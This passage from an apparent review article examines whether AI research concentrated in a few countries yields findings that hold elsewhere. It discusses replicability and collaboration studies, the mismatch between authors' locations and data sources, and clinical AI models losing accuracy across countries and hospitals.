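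AI research as a whole probably falls outside the narrow range, because it has hundreds of thousands of researchers and many of its tests are large. A small applied field could fall within it. For example, if an AI tool is slightly more accurate than surgeons and a few dozen teams each compare the two on 50 patients, an unlucky early result could end interest in a useful tool.

### Reading a paper and writing one together

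Links in Zollman's model represent access to results, while links on a collaboration map represent joint papers. Researchers in Beijing and Boston can read each other's papers without collaborating, so a map split into national groups may describe a community in which everyone has access to the same results.

Citations match the model's links more closely. A study of about 2.2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2019, described in a Brookings article, found that papers from American and European cities cited one another more often than chance would predict and cited papers from Beijing less often. Researchers in Beijing favoured both Eastern and Western work. Results may therefore spread more easily from West to East than in the other direction, although researchers can know about work they do not cite.

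In the model, the new method also has the same success rate for every scientist, so a result from one place holds everywhere. If a treatment were better in one country and worse in another, a community that agreed on either method would be wrong about one of them. The model is therefore relevant to whether a community finds the truth about one population, but not to external validity.

### Drug–gene claims

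*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) provides evidence from real research. It examines 51,292 claims from 3,363 published articles, each stating that a drug increases or decreases the expression of a gene in human tissue. It compares these claims with data from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots exposed cells to thousands of drugs and measured the response. A claim counted as replicated if the LINCS L1000 data showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen by chance about half the time.

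Among claims about drug effects that were consistent across the robots' experiments, those with little support, nearly all from a single paper, replicated roughly 60% of the time, 19% more often than chance. Claims with the strongest support, from about seven papers on average, replicated roughly 73% of the time, 45.5% more often than chance.

The team then examined 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and consistent results from the robots. For each claim, they measured how much the papers overlapped in authors, methods and references. For example, if two papers have five authors each and share two of them, the overlap is 2 out of 8 distinct authors, or 0.25. If a third paper shares no authors with either, the average overlap across the three pairs is 0.08, and the independence score is 1 minus that average, or 0.92.

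They also measured centralisation, which is high when a few researchers write most of the papers on a claim. The table gives each feature's odds ratio, which compares claims at the top of that feature's scale with claims at the bottom.

| Feature of the papers on a claim | Odds ratio for replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.2 | 9.1–59.3 |
| Independent authors | 6.3 | 4.1–9.8 |
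| Independent methods | 6.3 | 3.4–11.5 |
| Independent references | 5.5 | 2.6–11.8 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.27–0.48 |

In a model with all the features, support and centralisation accounted for most of the effect of the others. Among claims with many supporting papers, those from decentralised communities had about a 45% higher predicted probability of replicating. A claim studied only by a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper, however many papers supported it.

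Separate research communities may make findings more reliable partly because researchers seldom contradict themselves. Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% of the time if they did not.

The study is observational, so something else could explain part of the pattern. For example, a hard-to-test claim may attract only a few specialised teams. Matching the robots' results is also a limited test, because it covers only the direction of an effect in laboratory cells. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* makes the more general point that a finding can be both replicable and invalid.

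Danchev and colleagues measured overlap between authors, not between countries. Ten teams in Shanghai with no authors in common would count as independent, while a partnership between Boston and Beijing that wrote ten papers together would count as centralised. The results are evidence against relying on the same few people, wherever those people work. Danchev and colleagues recommend decentralised collaborations rather than isolation, with researchers not always working with the same partners.

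### Three meanings of "more collaboration"

The arguments for and against collaboration often seem to conflict because people use the word for different things:

- **Co-authorship:** researchers in several countries write a paper together, whoever supplied the data.
- **Pooled data:** one study combines data from several countries.
- **Independent replication:** a team in another country repeats a study on its own data, without the original authors.

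Danchev and colleagues' findings support independent replication, although they do not show that a team abroad is better than an unrelated team nearby. Zollman's model supports letting some researchers keep testing a method after others have given up on it, which is close to independent replication. Neither is an argument against international co-authorship.

Rosenstock and colleagues' results support pooling data, because larger batches are misleading less often. Suppose a new method succeeds 51% of the time and the old one 50%. In a batch of 1,000 patients, the new method will look worse 25% of the time. If ten countries pool 1,000 patients each, that chance falls to about 2%.

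This calculation assumes that the method works equally well in all ten countries. If it does not, pooling the data can hide the difference. For example, if an AI model is right for 90% of 900 patients in one country and 60% of 100 patients in another, its overall accuracy is 87%. Reporting each country separately avoids the problem, but 100 patients give only a rough estimate. An independent replication in the second country would reveal the poor result directly.

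When a replication gives a different result, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is the second team's patients, its equipment or a mistake. This is the hidden moderator problem. A joint study with one protocol rules out some of these explanations, but any flaw in the protocol then affects every team's results.

### Joint papers by the United States and China

The main evidence for the benefits of joint AI papers comes from *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021 in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scientific publications. The study assigned each paper to the country of its last author and counted it as joint if at least one co-author worked in the other country.

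Joint papers tend to have larger teams, and Chinese-led ones more often come from a leading institution, so they might receive more citations anyway. To allow for this, the team used coarsened exact matching, which compares only papers in the same category, here defined by publication year, team size and the last author's affiliation. They measured impact by the number of citations in the first two years after publication.

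Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than matched papers without them throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors did no better than matched papers in the first decade, but received significantly more citations in the last five years. The claim in the paper's abstract that the two countries are always more impactful together is therefore too strong for American-led work. The paper plots the gap by year but gives no overall figure.

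The pattern was broadly the same when the team compared papers with the same last author and when they counted citations over five years. The advantage was greater in AI than in seven other areas of computer science, such as databases and computer security. Joint papers were also more likely to appear at five leading AI conferences, where reviewers do not see the authors' names, but larger teams and stronger institutions could partly explain that result.

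The team also checked whether researchers were simply citing their own country's work. The advantage remained when they counted only citations from outside the United States for American-led papers and only those from outside China for Chinese-led papers. But a Chinese co-author may bring an American-led paper to the attention of readers in China, whose citations would still count. Counting only citations from third countries would better test whether the work itself had improved.

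Matching also cannot show why researchers chose to work together, and they may save foreign partnerships for their most promising projects. Foreign partners do not always come from separate communities, either. AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China had American co-authors on 54% of their later papers, compared with 3% for similar scientists who had not moved. Some joint papers therefore continue existing relationships, a kind of overlap that Danchev and colleagues associate with less replicable claims.

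The advantage extends beyond this pair of countries. China's joint papers with India, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada had more impact than its joint papers with the United States. Outside AI the evidence is mixed. Shih and Wagner (2024) report in *The Trap of Securitizing Science* that joint US–China research receives more citations than work by either country alone. AlShebli and colleagues mention a study of six broad fields, which found that domestic collaborations had more impact for both countries.

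Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether its findings are accurate or apply widely. A model that works only in the hospital that built it can receive thousands of citations, some of them from papers that criticise it. The study is therefore evidence that co-authorship helps produce work that other researchers notice, but it does not show whether joint papers replicate more often, use data from both countries or apply to more people.

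### The policy dispute

The decline in US–China collaboration has made these questions political. In November 2026, Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* brought together experts who disagree about how open the United States should be.

The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (2025) argues that China now leads in many areas of science, so blanket restrictions would cut the United States off from useful knowledge. Shih and Wagner add that restrictions will not make Western economies more competitive. Wagner also co-wrote the Quincy paper, so the two sources are not fully independent.

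Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence official, is more guarded in a discussion published by the National Academies. Puglisi accepts collaboration only if it is transparent and reciprocal, and rejects the idea that the United States needs China to solve global problems.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wants other agencies to copy the National Science Foundation's ban on work with restricted entities. Peter Michelson, a physicist at Stanford University, believes the ban would only harm American science. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports both views in *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), its summary of a report in the journal *Science*.

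The dispute is mainly about security and competitiveness, but the rules could also affect whether findings hold in other countries. The foundation plans to apply its ban in fiscal 2027, according to *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* (Hsiao, 2026). As of July, universities were still asking what counted as collaboration, and whether it included conversations at conferences or shared authorship of work done independently. Tsinghua University, the most common affiliation at NeurIPS 2025, was not on the restricted list, although a broader proposal from the White House budget office would cover it.

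A ban would probably reduce joint papers and pooled data most, because they require a partnership. Independent replication does not require one. For example, a hospital in Wuhan can test a published American model without working with its developers. But the hospital may need the original code or advice on running it, and American researchers who fear breaking the rules may be reluctant to help.

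## Whether authors' location predicts whose data are used

The second premise of the concentration argument is that researchers get their data, participants and expert labels from nearby. If they do, authors' locations roughly match those of the people their findings describe. Reviews that record the authors' country and the data's country separately can test this, and their results vary with how researchers obtain their data.

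### Clinical AI papers from 2019

For the largest comparison, *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022) searched the medical database PubMed for AI papers published in a single year, 2019. They screened 2,000 of the 30,576 results by hand, trained a language model on those decisions and used it to sort the rest. This left 7,314 original studies with a medical use.

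China had the most authors (24.0%), followed by the United States (18.4%). The order was reversed for the databases used in the papers, with 40.8% from the United States and 13.7% from China. The country with the most authors was therefore not the main source of data.

Reuse of American data could produce this gap. Suppose each paper's authors all work in one country, and each team outside the United States uses either its own country's data or an American database. If 27% of those teams chose the American database, the United States would supply 40.8% of the data. China's share would then be 17%, still above the observed 13.7%. Chinese teams may have used foreign data more often than others, or their papers may have had more authors.

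MIMIC-III is a widely shared public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Celi and colleagues describe how language models built on its clinical notes later helped researchers process medical text in Japanese. Public data are much scarcer elsewhere. For example, 172 countries with about 3.5 billion people had no public repository of eye-disease data.

### How reliable the country labels are

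The two sets of percentages come from different methods. For authors, software took the country from each affiliation. Celi and colleagues call this "nationality", but acknowledge that nationality and affiliation can differ, since their own team comes from six countries and yet has mostly American affiliations. The software counted every author, so a paper with 20 authors had ten times the weight of a paper with two.

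For databases, reviewers read two random samples of 300 papers and looked for the source of the data. They found it in 254 papers in one sample and 251 in the other. The results differ considerably:

| Source of the database | First sample | Second sample | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.8% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| China | 11.8% | 15.5% | 13.7% |

Celi and colleagues judged the samples comparable and merged them. But two random samples of this size should differ by more than nine percentage points only about one time in 20, and by 16 points less than one time in a thousand. The medical specialty labels have a similar problem, with 48.4% of papers labelled radiology in one sample and 30.1% in the other. Either the samples were not fully random or the reviewers labelled papers differently.

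Some of the country labels also appear to be simple mistakes. The first sample has five databases from South Korea and four from North Korea, while the second has ten from South Korea and none from the North. The four labeled North Korean are probably from South Korea.

The true American share of the data is therefore uncertain, and could be nearer a third than two-fifths. Even a third is well above the American share of authors. In both samples, China supplied a smaller share of the data than of the authors. In the reuse example, the two samples would imply that between 18% and 37% of teams outside the United States used American data.

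### Reviews published in 2026

Newer reviews cover narrower subjects, and the direction of the mismatch between authors' locations and data sources varies. Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention*, examined 46 studies on predicting deaths around birth. European and North American institutions produced 32 of the studies but only 12 of the datasets. Asia supplied 21 datasets, Africa seven and South America five.

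In this field, researchers in rich countries often analyse data from poorer ones, where most newborn deaths occur. One team, for example, built its model with surveillance data from India, Nepal and Bangladesh. Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia together account for more than 80% of newborn deaths.

In a later passage of the review, Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz confuse the two locations. They write that 69.6% of the studies use datasets from Europe and North America, but that figure is the share of authors (32 of 46). By their own count, the share of datasets is 26%. They use the wrong figure to argue that the models may not suit poorer countries, although Brazil, India, Bangladesh and Tanzania alone supplied 17 of the 46 datasets.

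The author counts are also inconsistent. Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz count one South American paper but elsewhere credit three to a single Brazilian team. Their totals probably somewhat overstate the gap between where authors work and where the data come from, but reassigning two papers to South America would not close it.

Authors' and patients' locations match more closely for AI tools that hospitals already use. In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) reviewed 171 studies of tools that regulators had approved or that clinics were using. Among the 164 studies with patients from one country, 47 were in China (28.7%) and 31 in the United States (18.9%). The other seven studies included patients from several countries and had 2,031 of the 209,772 patients, about 1%.

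The developers were in similar places, with China, the United States, South Korea and Germany accounting for more than half of the studies. One would expect this when a team has to test a tool on patients in the clinic, since old scans from another continent would not show how it performs there.

But a match between countries can hide differences within them. Chen and colleagues found that the Chinese and American patients came mainly from affluent regions or cities. Chen's team also excluded 339 of the 510 studies that reached this stage because details of the patients or the results were missing, so the pattern among all such tools could be different.

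The table compares these reviews with the review of cancer classifiers by Mohamadi and colleagues.

| Research | Where authors work | Where data or patients come from |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical AI, 2019 | China 24%, US 18% | China 14%, US 41% |
| Deaths around birth | Europe and North America 70% | Europe and North America 26% |
| Cancer classifiers | China 56% | China 47% |
| Tools in clinical use | China, US, South Korea and Germany over 50% | China, US and South Korea 54% |

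In the cancer review, 42 papers had Chinese first authors and 35 used Chinese data. Between two and 35 papers could have had both, so the similar totals do not prove that each team used data from its own country. At least seven papers with Chinese first authors used no Chinese data. Testing whether location predicts data use requires comparing authors and data paper by paper.

### Studies that recruit people

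Research on how people use computers provides such a test. Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021), in *How WEIRD is CHI?*, read all 3,269 papers from the 2016 to 2020 editions of CHI, the field's leading conference, to see how far the WEIRD critique applies to it. They could identify the participants' country in 1,076 of the 2,768 papers with human participants.

In 874 of these papers (81.2%), participants came from the country of at least one author, and apparently from nowhere else. In the other 202, at least some participants came from a country where no author worked. Of those 202 papers, 108 had no participants from any author's country, and the other 94 must have sampled both an author's country and another one. About 90% of the papers therefore recruited in at least one author's country.

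Chance could not produce so close a match. American participants appeared in 46% of the papers, and no other country's in more than 16%. If authors from a single country picked another paper's participants at random, they would find their compatriots at most 46% of the time. (About 23% of the papers had authors in several countries, which makes a match somewhat easier.)

Two features of the method make the exact figure uncertain:

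- Linxen and colleagues sometimes inferred the participants' country from the affiliations, for example when a paper mentioned recruiting at a "local university" and all the authors worked in one country. Such papers match by definition, which raises the figure.
- They could not identify a country for 1,692 papers. Authors rarely name the country when readers can assume it is the United States, so many of these papers may be by American teams with American participants. Including them could raise the figure further.

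Online recruitment may weaken the link between where authors work and where their participants live. The number of CHI papers with participants from more than one country rose from an average of nine a year in 2016–2018 to about 30 a year in 2019 and 2020. Many of the largest and most varied samples came from surveys, behavioural logs and experiments on websites. A researcher in Basel can run an online experiment in ten countries, and their affiliation does not show where the participants live.

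*WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) examined papers from a conference on social media research and found that 37% of those with a clear country relied only on Western data, compared with 76% at CHI. It does not establish whether the papers' authors also came from more varied places, but collecting the data did not require anyone to visit a laboratory.

### Studies that reuse datasets

Like CHI research, the fairness research that Septiandri and colleagues studied at the FAccT conference has mostly Western participants, but FAccT researchers obtained their data very differently. Of the 128 papers, 90 (70.3%) used only existing datasets, 35 used only data that the authors had collected, for example through interviews, and three used both.

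Twenty-three papers used the Adult dataset, which contains American census records on income, and 21 used COMPAS, which covers American criminal defendants. Another 13 used a set of 1,000 German credit records. Mainly because of that dataset, Germany ranked second among the countries studied, with 20 papers. Many of the papers used the credit records only because they were available, so a map of participants would overstate interest in Germany.

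Data that the authors collected themselves came from a wider range of places than existing datasets and seemed to be more local. Septiandri and colleagues found no significant difference between the two types of data in how WEIRD the countries were, but their tests did not address whether the data came from the authors' own country. An American team uses data from its own country whether it interviews people nearby or uses the Adult dataset, which is also American.

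*State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 public collections of abdominal CT scans and found that only 23,746 of the 47,049 scans listed are original. The others are copies from earlier collections, mostly from a few sources such as LiTS, a set of liver scans from Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Israel and France.

About 75% of the collections come from North America and Europe, and most of Africa, South Asia and the Middle East contribute none. Most of the review's authors work in Tehran, but Iran is not among the contributing countries. If they trained a model on these scans, a collaboration map would show an Iranian study, although its patients would be mainly Western.

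Even a dataset's own country label can mislead. Danaei and colleagues list WORD as a Chinese collection from a single centre, but about 12% of its 170 scans come from LiTS. One of their tables places the Swiss hospitals that supplied another collection, TotalSegmentator, in "Chine", probably because someone read the Swiss country code, CH, as China. They put the American share of datasets at 21%, although 15 of the 45 (33%) contain scans only from American centres. The 21% may be a share of all country-dataset pairs, which gives more weight to collections from many countries.

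Copying also makes it harder to test models properly. AbdomenCT-1K has 1,112 scans from 12 centres, but 95% of them come from other collections. If a team trains a model on it and then tests the model on one of those collections, some of the test patients may also be in the training data. The test would then not be a true external validation, although it would look like one.

In 2018, another team built a dataset called DenseVNet from 90 existing scans and had experts outline organs that the original datasets had not fully covered. When scans are reused this way, the patients and the labellers can be in different countries, and the researchers who later train a model can be in a third. If the labels reflect local medical habits, as in the earlier example of surgeons who operate early, a reader would need to know all three countries.

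### Who supplies the datasets

If most researchers reuse a few datasets, the location of the datasets' creators may matter more than that of their users. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, found that machine learning research was concentrating on fewer datasets, and that researchers at a few elite institutions had created many of the popular ones.

Other measures show a similar concentration in use:

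- *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the most popular 5% of computer vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95%. For language datasets, the top 10% matched the rest.
- On Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and data, 82 of about 24,000 datasets received 80% of the downloads, according to *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024).
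- *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) reports that 83% of Hugging Face datasets had fewer than 100 downloads in 2024.

These figures count datasets rather than their makers, and downloading a dataset is not the same as publishing a study that uses it. The clearest evidence from 2026 on the makers covers medical benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. *InclusionMed* (2026) surveyed 388 of them, nearly all released in 2025 or 2026. Institutions in the United States released 37% and institutions in China 32%.

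The survey assigned each benchmark to the country of the first institution listed, so it has the same weakness as an affiliation map. For example, a Chinese team can release a test made from American exam questions. English appears in 88% of the benchmarks, so at least half of all the benchmarks include English and come from outside the United States. Some of those are from other English-speaking countries, but many teams evidently build tests in a foreign language.

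A dataset's language is also a poor guide to which country it represents. *AtlasNLP* (2026), which catalogues the countries that language datasets represent, found that datasets in some widely used languages mostly represent one or a few countries, while datasets in others represent many. Ten countries accounted for almost half of the links between datasets and countries.

The countries represented in images collected from the web depend heavily on the language of the captions. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined captions that mention everyday things such as houses, roads and flags. English captions over-represented the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, while Japanese captions most often referred to Japan.

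The American lead is smaller in large image datasets than in medical data. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that the United States accounted for 14% to 21% of the captions with an identifiable country in four such datasets. In a fifth, the leading country was Iceland, probably because of repeated content or a flaw in how the images were collected.

Some applied fields use many different datasets instead of relying on a few shared ones. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 204 papers from three conferences on data and AI in education, which used 172 open datasets. Of these, 132 appeared in only one paper and 20 appeared in three or more. Affiliations may therefore be a better guide to whose data are used in education than in medical imaging, although authors may not have collected a dataset themselves even if it appears in only one of these papers.

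### When an affiliation is a useful guide

Authors' affiliations are a good guide to where their data come from when they have to meet the people they study, as in a laboratory experiment, a classroom trial or a test of a tool on a hospital's own patients, but a poor guide when they can download the data. Online experiments and privately shared hospital records fall in between, so a reader has to check each paper.

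Linxen and colleagues recommend more collaboration between Western and non-Western countries, which should help if each partner recruits participants at home. At CHI, papers with authors in more countries tended to have participants from less educated, less industrialised and less wealthy countries, with correlations of about −0.2. At FAccT, where most papers reuse data, Septiandri and colleagues found correlations close to zero.

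One would expect that contrast if a foreign co-author brings new participants to a study that recruits people but not to one that downloads its data. The evidence is weak, however, because the FAccT sample had only 128 papers, too few to rule out a correlation as strong as the one at CHI.

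## Whether clinical AI loses accuracy in another country

The third premise of the concentration argument is that results depend on features that vary between regions. Researchers can test this for clinical AI by running a finished model on patients in another country and comparing its accuracy there with its accuracy at home. Some models have lost almost no accuracy, while one did hardly better than guessing.

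Most of these studies measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The AUC does not depend directly on how common the disease is, so a fall in AUC is a separate problem from the drop in the share of warnings that are correct where a disease is rarer.

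### A COVID-19 model from Oxford in Vietnam

*Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Dung and colleagues, 2024) tested a British model for detecting COVID-19 at two hospitals in Vietnam. The model uses vital signs and blood tests to estimate whether a patient has the disease, so that staff can separate likely cases early. The training data came from Oxford and covered 114,957 patients from before the pandemic and 701 with confirmed infections from the first wave. The test data covered 72,223 patients at four British hospital groups, including later patients at Oxford, and 3,431 patients in Vietnam.

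The model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.82 at the British hospitals, 0.58 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.52 in Hanoi, where it was statistically no different from guessing. In Ho Chi Minh City the model flagged 91% of the patients with COVID-19, but also 86% of those without it. Only about a third of the patients it cleared there were free of the disease, compared with more than 94% in Britain.

The patients differed as well as the country. The British patients came to emergency departments with all kinds of complaints, and 4% to 12% of them had COVID-19. The Vietnamese hospitals specialise in infectious diseases and took severe cases during the pandemic. Their data came from intensive care units, where 65% to 75% of patients had COVID-19 and many of the others had another infection. Yang and colleagues point out that it is much harder to distinguish COVID-19 from bacterial pneumonia than from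 a broken leg.

The Vietnamese database also lacked some of the measurements that the original British model used, so the team trained a version on the measurements that both countries had. Dropping the other measurements alone lowered the AUC in Britain by about 0.05 to 0.10. Some Vietnamese values were also implausible, such as a haemoglobin level so low that someone may have entered it in the wrong unit.

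The team then tried two remedies. They built new models from Vietnamese data alone, and they tried transfer learning, in which developers continue training an existing model on a smaller set of local patients. The table shows the AUC of each version at the two hospitals.

| Model | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford model, unchanged | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Built from scratch in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.66 | 0.64 |
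| Built from scratch in Hanoi | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Oxford model, adjusted in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Oxford model, adjusted in Hanoi | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The best adjustment recovered about half of the AUC lost in Hanoi and three-fifths of that lost in Ho Chi Minh City, relative to an AUC of about 0.79 at Oxford.

Even a model trained from scratch in Ho Chi Minh City and tested on later patients at the same hospital reached only 0.66, so part of the gap between Britain and Vietnam probably reflects a harder task. However, 0.66 is not the best possible result, since that model learned from at most about 730 patients. The adjusted Oxford model did better, which suggests that the British data contained information that also applied to Vietnamese patients.

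Yang and colleagues also mention ethnicity as a possible cause, because most of the British patients were white. They did not have enough demographic data to test this.

### Eye screening in Zambia, India and Thailand

AI can detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. Bellemo, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence using deep learning*, trained a model on 76,370 photographs from Singapore's screening programme and tested it on 1,574 people with diabetes who had visited a mobile screening unit in one of five Zambian towns. The model detected 92% of the eyes that needed a referral and cleared 89% of the others, with an AUC of 0.973.

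The model lost little or no accuracy in Zambia. Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, quote a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 91.6% from an earlier test by the Singapore group. In Zambia, the model detected a slightly higher share of cases and raised slightly more false alarms, which could come from a small difference in the cutoff it uses to flag a case.

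Nunez do Rio and colleagues' own study found much lower accuracy with a commercial algorithm, also from Singapore. Field workers in India went from house to house with handheld cameras and photographed the eyes of 11,199 people. The algorithm detected only 63% of the eyes with retinopathy that needed a referral, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged as having such retinopathy actually had it.

The photographs are the most likely reason. The developers trained the algorithm on images that clinical experts took with fixed cameras after dilating the patient's pupils, whereas the Indian field workers had little training and did not dilate pupils. People also found the images difficult to grade, and agreement between two human graders was only moderate, at 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The algorithm's agreement with the final human grades was 0.47. The graders also had an advantage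 over the algorithm, because they could use every image of an eye, while the algorithm was designed for only one view.

*Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a model trained on photographs that field workers took with handheld cameras at 20 sites across India. It detected 94% of the eyes that needed a referral and cleared 96% of the others, so the country itself does not seem to be what lowers accuracy. The result is not fully comparable with the test of the imported algorithm, though, because the developers tested their model at the same sites where they collected its training data. They also included 16,247 eyes, compared with 20,489 in the other test, and may have left out more of the poor images.

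How a study handles poor images can greatly affect its results. At some of the Indian sites, more than 30% of eyes could not be graded. In Thailand's national screening programme, an algorithm detected 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for human graders, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. That test included only images clear enough to grade, 25,326 in total.

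### Fetal ultrasound in five African countries

The equipment also seems to explain much of the variation in a study of pregnancy ultrasound scans. In *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023) trained a model on scans from 1,792 patients in Spain. The model identifies which part of the fetus an image shows, such as the head or the thigh bone, but doesn't make diagnoses.

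The average AUC was above 0.95 in Denmark, where hospitals used the same make of scanner as in Spain. It was 0.979 in Algeria, which used one of the same scanner series and a similar protocol. Results were lower and less consistent in the other four African countries, Malawi, Egypt, Uganda and Ghana. Three of these four used scanners from other manufacturers, and the Egyptian clinic had a model with lower image quality.

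The researchers then retrained the last four layers of the model on a few scans from each African country. This raised the AUC above 0.98 in all five. Scans from four to six local patients were enough to reach the best performance, and the adjusted models beat models trained only on African scans:

| Country | Trained only on local scans | Spanish model, adjusted locally |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 0.933 | 0.992 |
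| Egypt | 0.908 | 0.988 |
| Algeria | 0.903 | 0.998 |
| Uganda | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Ghana | 0.976 | 0.986 |

The recovery was much more complete than in Vietnam, possibly because naming a body part is easier than diagnosing an infection in very sick patients. But each African country supplied only 25 patients, and the team used half of them for testing, which is too few to show how well the model would perform on a whole country's scans.

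### Losses in review articles

Reviews often quote such results without the details that explain them. El Arab, Al Moosa and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Perinatal Care Pathways*, report that recall, the share of true cases a model finds, can fall from 0.95 to 0.80 when a model from a rich setting is used on patients in a poorer one. The lower figure, for ultrasound in African cohorts, comes from an earlier review and may well go back to the Spanish model. Adjusting that model with data from a few local patients brought its average recall to 0.92, so a reader who saw only the fall to 0.80 would not know that most of it could be reversed.

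Salazar-Garcés, Morales-Urrutia and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating AI-driven precision oncology for breast cancer in low- and middle-income countries* that models trained on genetic data from rich countries show "consistent declines" in poorer ones. Their example is a model that predicts the response to CDK4/6 inhibitors, drugs that slow the division of cancer cells. They report an AUC of 0.9956 on data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American collection of tumour samples, and 0.9795 in a Chinese cohort.

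The fall is small, although the model would put about 21 in every 1,000 pairs of patients in the wrong order, up from four. The Atlas had largely finished collecting tumours before the first of these drugs reached the market in 2015, so few of its patients could have taken one. Both scores therefore probably measure agreement with an estimated response, which makes them weak evidence about how well the model predicts real responses in either country.

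The review also includes Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. Its recommendations matched those of Indian doctors in 80% of cases where the cancer had not spread and 45% where it had. In one Chinese study, the match was 77% for patients receiving treatment after surgery and 27.5% for those whose cancer had spread. Agreement varied far more with the stage of the disease than with the country. However, these figures measure agreement with local doctors, who may sometimes have been wrong.

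### Hard cases and weak models

An accuracy figure from abroad is easier to interpret when doctors have tried the same cases, as they did in *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness* (Wongveerasin, Tongdee and Saiviroonporn, 2024). The researchers trained a prize-winning model to check whether breathing tubes, feeding tubes and catheters are in the right position, using a public set of 30,083 chest X-rays from a competition run by Australian and New Zealand radiologists. The model's AUC was 0.967 on X-rays from the public set and 0.70 on 303 X-rays from intensive care units at a hospital in Bangkok.

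| Type of tube | Public set | Bangkok | Two trainee radiologists in Bangkok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.83 and 0.85 |
| Central venous catheter | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 and 0.85 |
| Feeding tube | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.61 and 0.60 |

The model did as well as the trainees on catheters. Neither did well on feeding tubes, but only 39 of the patients had one, and in a third of these the X-ray did not show the whole tube. The clearest failure of the model itself was on breathing tubes, where the trainees did much better.

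The researchers largely fixed this without any training data from Bangkok. They changed the model so that it located the tip of the breathing tube, and added a rule based on the distance from the tip to the point where the windpipe divides. The AUC for breathing tubes rose to 0.86, about the same as the trainees'. The original model had probably relied on patterns in the public X-rays that did not hold in Bangkok, whereas the correct distance is much the same everywhere.

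### Differences between hospitals in one country

If national differences caused most of the losses in accuracy, models should stay accurate when moved between hospitals within a country, and sometimes they do. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* used routine records of 6,452 patients from three Dutch organisations to predict poor treatment results. The developers trained a model at each organisation and tested it at the other two. The AUC was between 0.77 and 0.80, whether a model was tested where it was trained or at another of the three.

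Results were more mixed across the British hospitals in the COVID-19 study. The AUC hardly varied between them, so the model ranked patients about equally well at each. But a hospital also needs a threshold, the score above which it treats a patient as a likely case. The team set one threshold to detect 85% of cases, and it detected 84% in Portsmouth and 69% in Bedfordshire. The same model would therefore have missed almost twice the share of cases in Bedfordshire as in Portsmouth, although both are in the same country.

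In India, the imported algorithm's results varied widely across the 20 sites. Overall it picked out 72% of the eyes that needed a hospital visit because of retinopathy or an unreadable image, but at two sites it picked out more than 90%. Results differed less between the Vietnamese hospitals. The model built in Hanoi fell from 0.66 at home to 0.61 in Ho Chi Minh City, and the one built in Ho Chi Minh City fell from 0.66 to 0.64 in Hanoi.

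Whether a model has moved to another country still gives some indication of how much accuracy it will lose. The two largest losses in AUC, of more than 0.2, both occurred when a model moved to another country, while the British hospitals' average scores were within about 0.06 of one another. Moving to another country may change the patients, equipment and records all at once, as it did between Oxford and Vietnam, whereas a move between two British emergency departments changes less.

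But knowing that a model comes from another country is a poor substitute for knowing how the two settings differ. The Singapore model did well in Zambia and the Spanish model did well in Algeria, though someone judging by national wealth or distance would have expected both to struggle. A hospital would learn more by asking which cameras the developers used, which patients they included and whether its own records contain the same measurements.

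### Psychiatric models and new trials of the same disease

A model can also fail on new patients without an obvious change of setting. The best-known example is a 2024 study by Adam Chekroud and colleagues, which used trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018) describes a first version of the work, with 1,511 patients from five trials. The model used 125 measurements from the start of each trial, including symptoms, blood tests and vital signs, to predict who would improve within four weeks.

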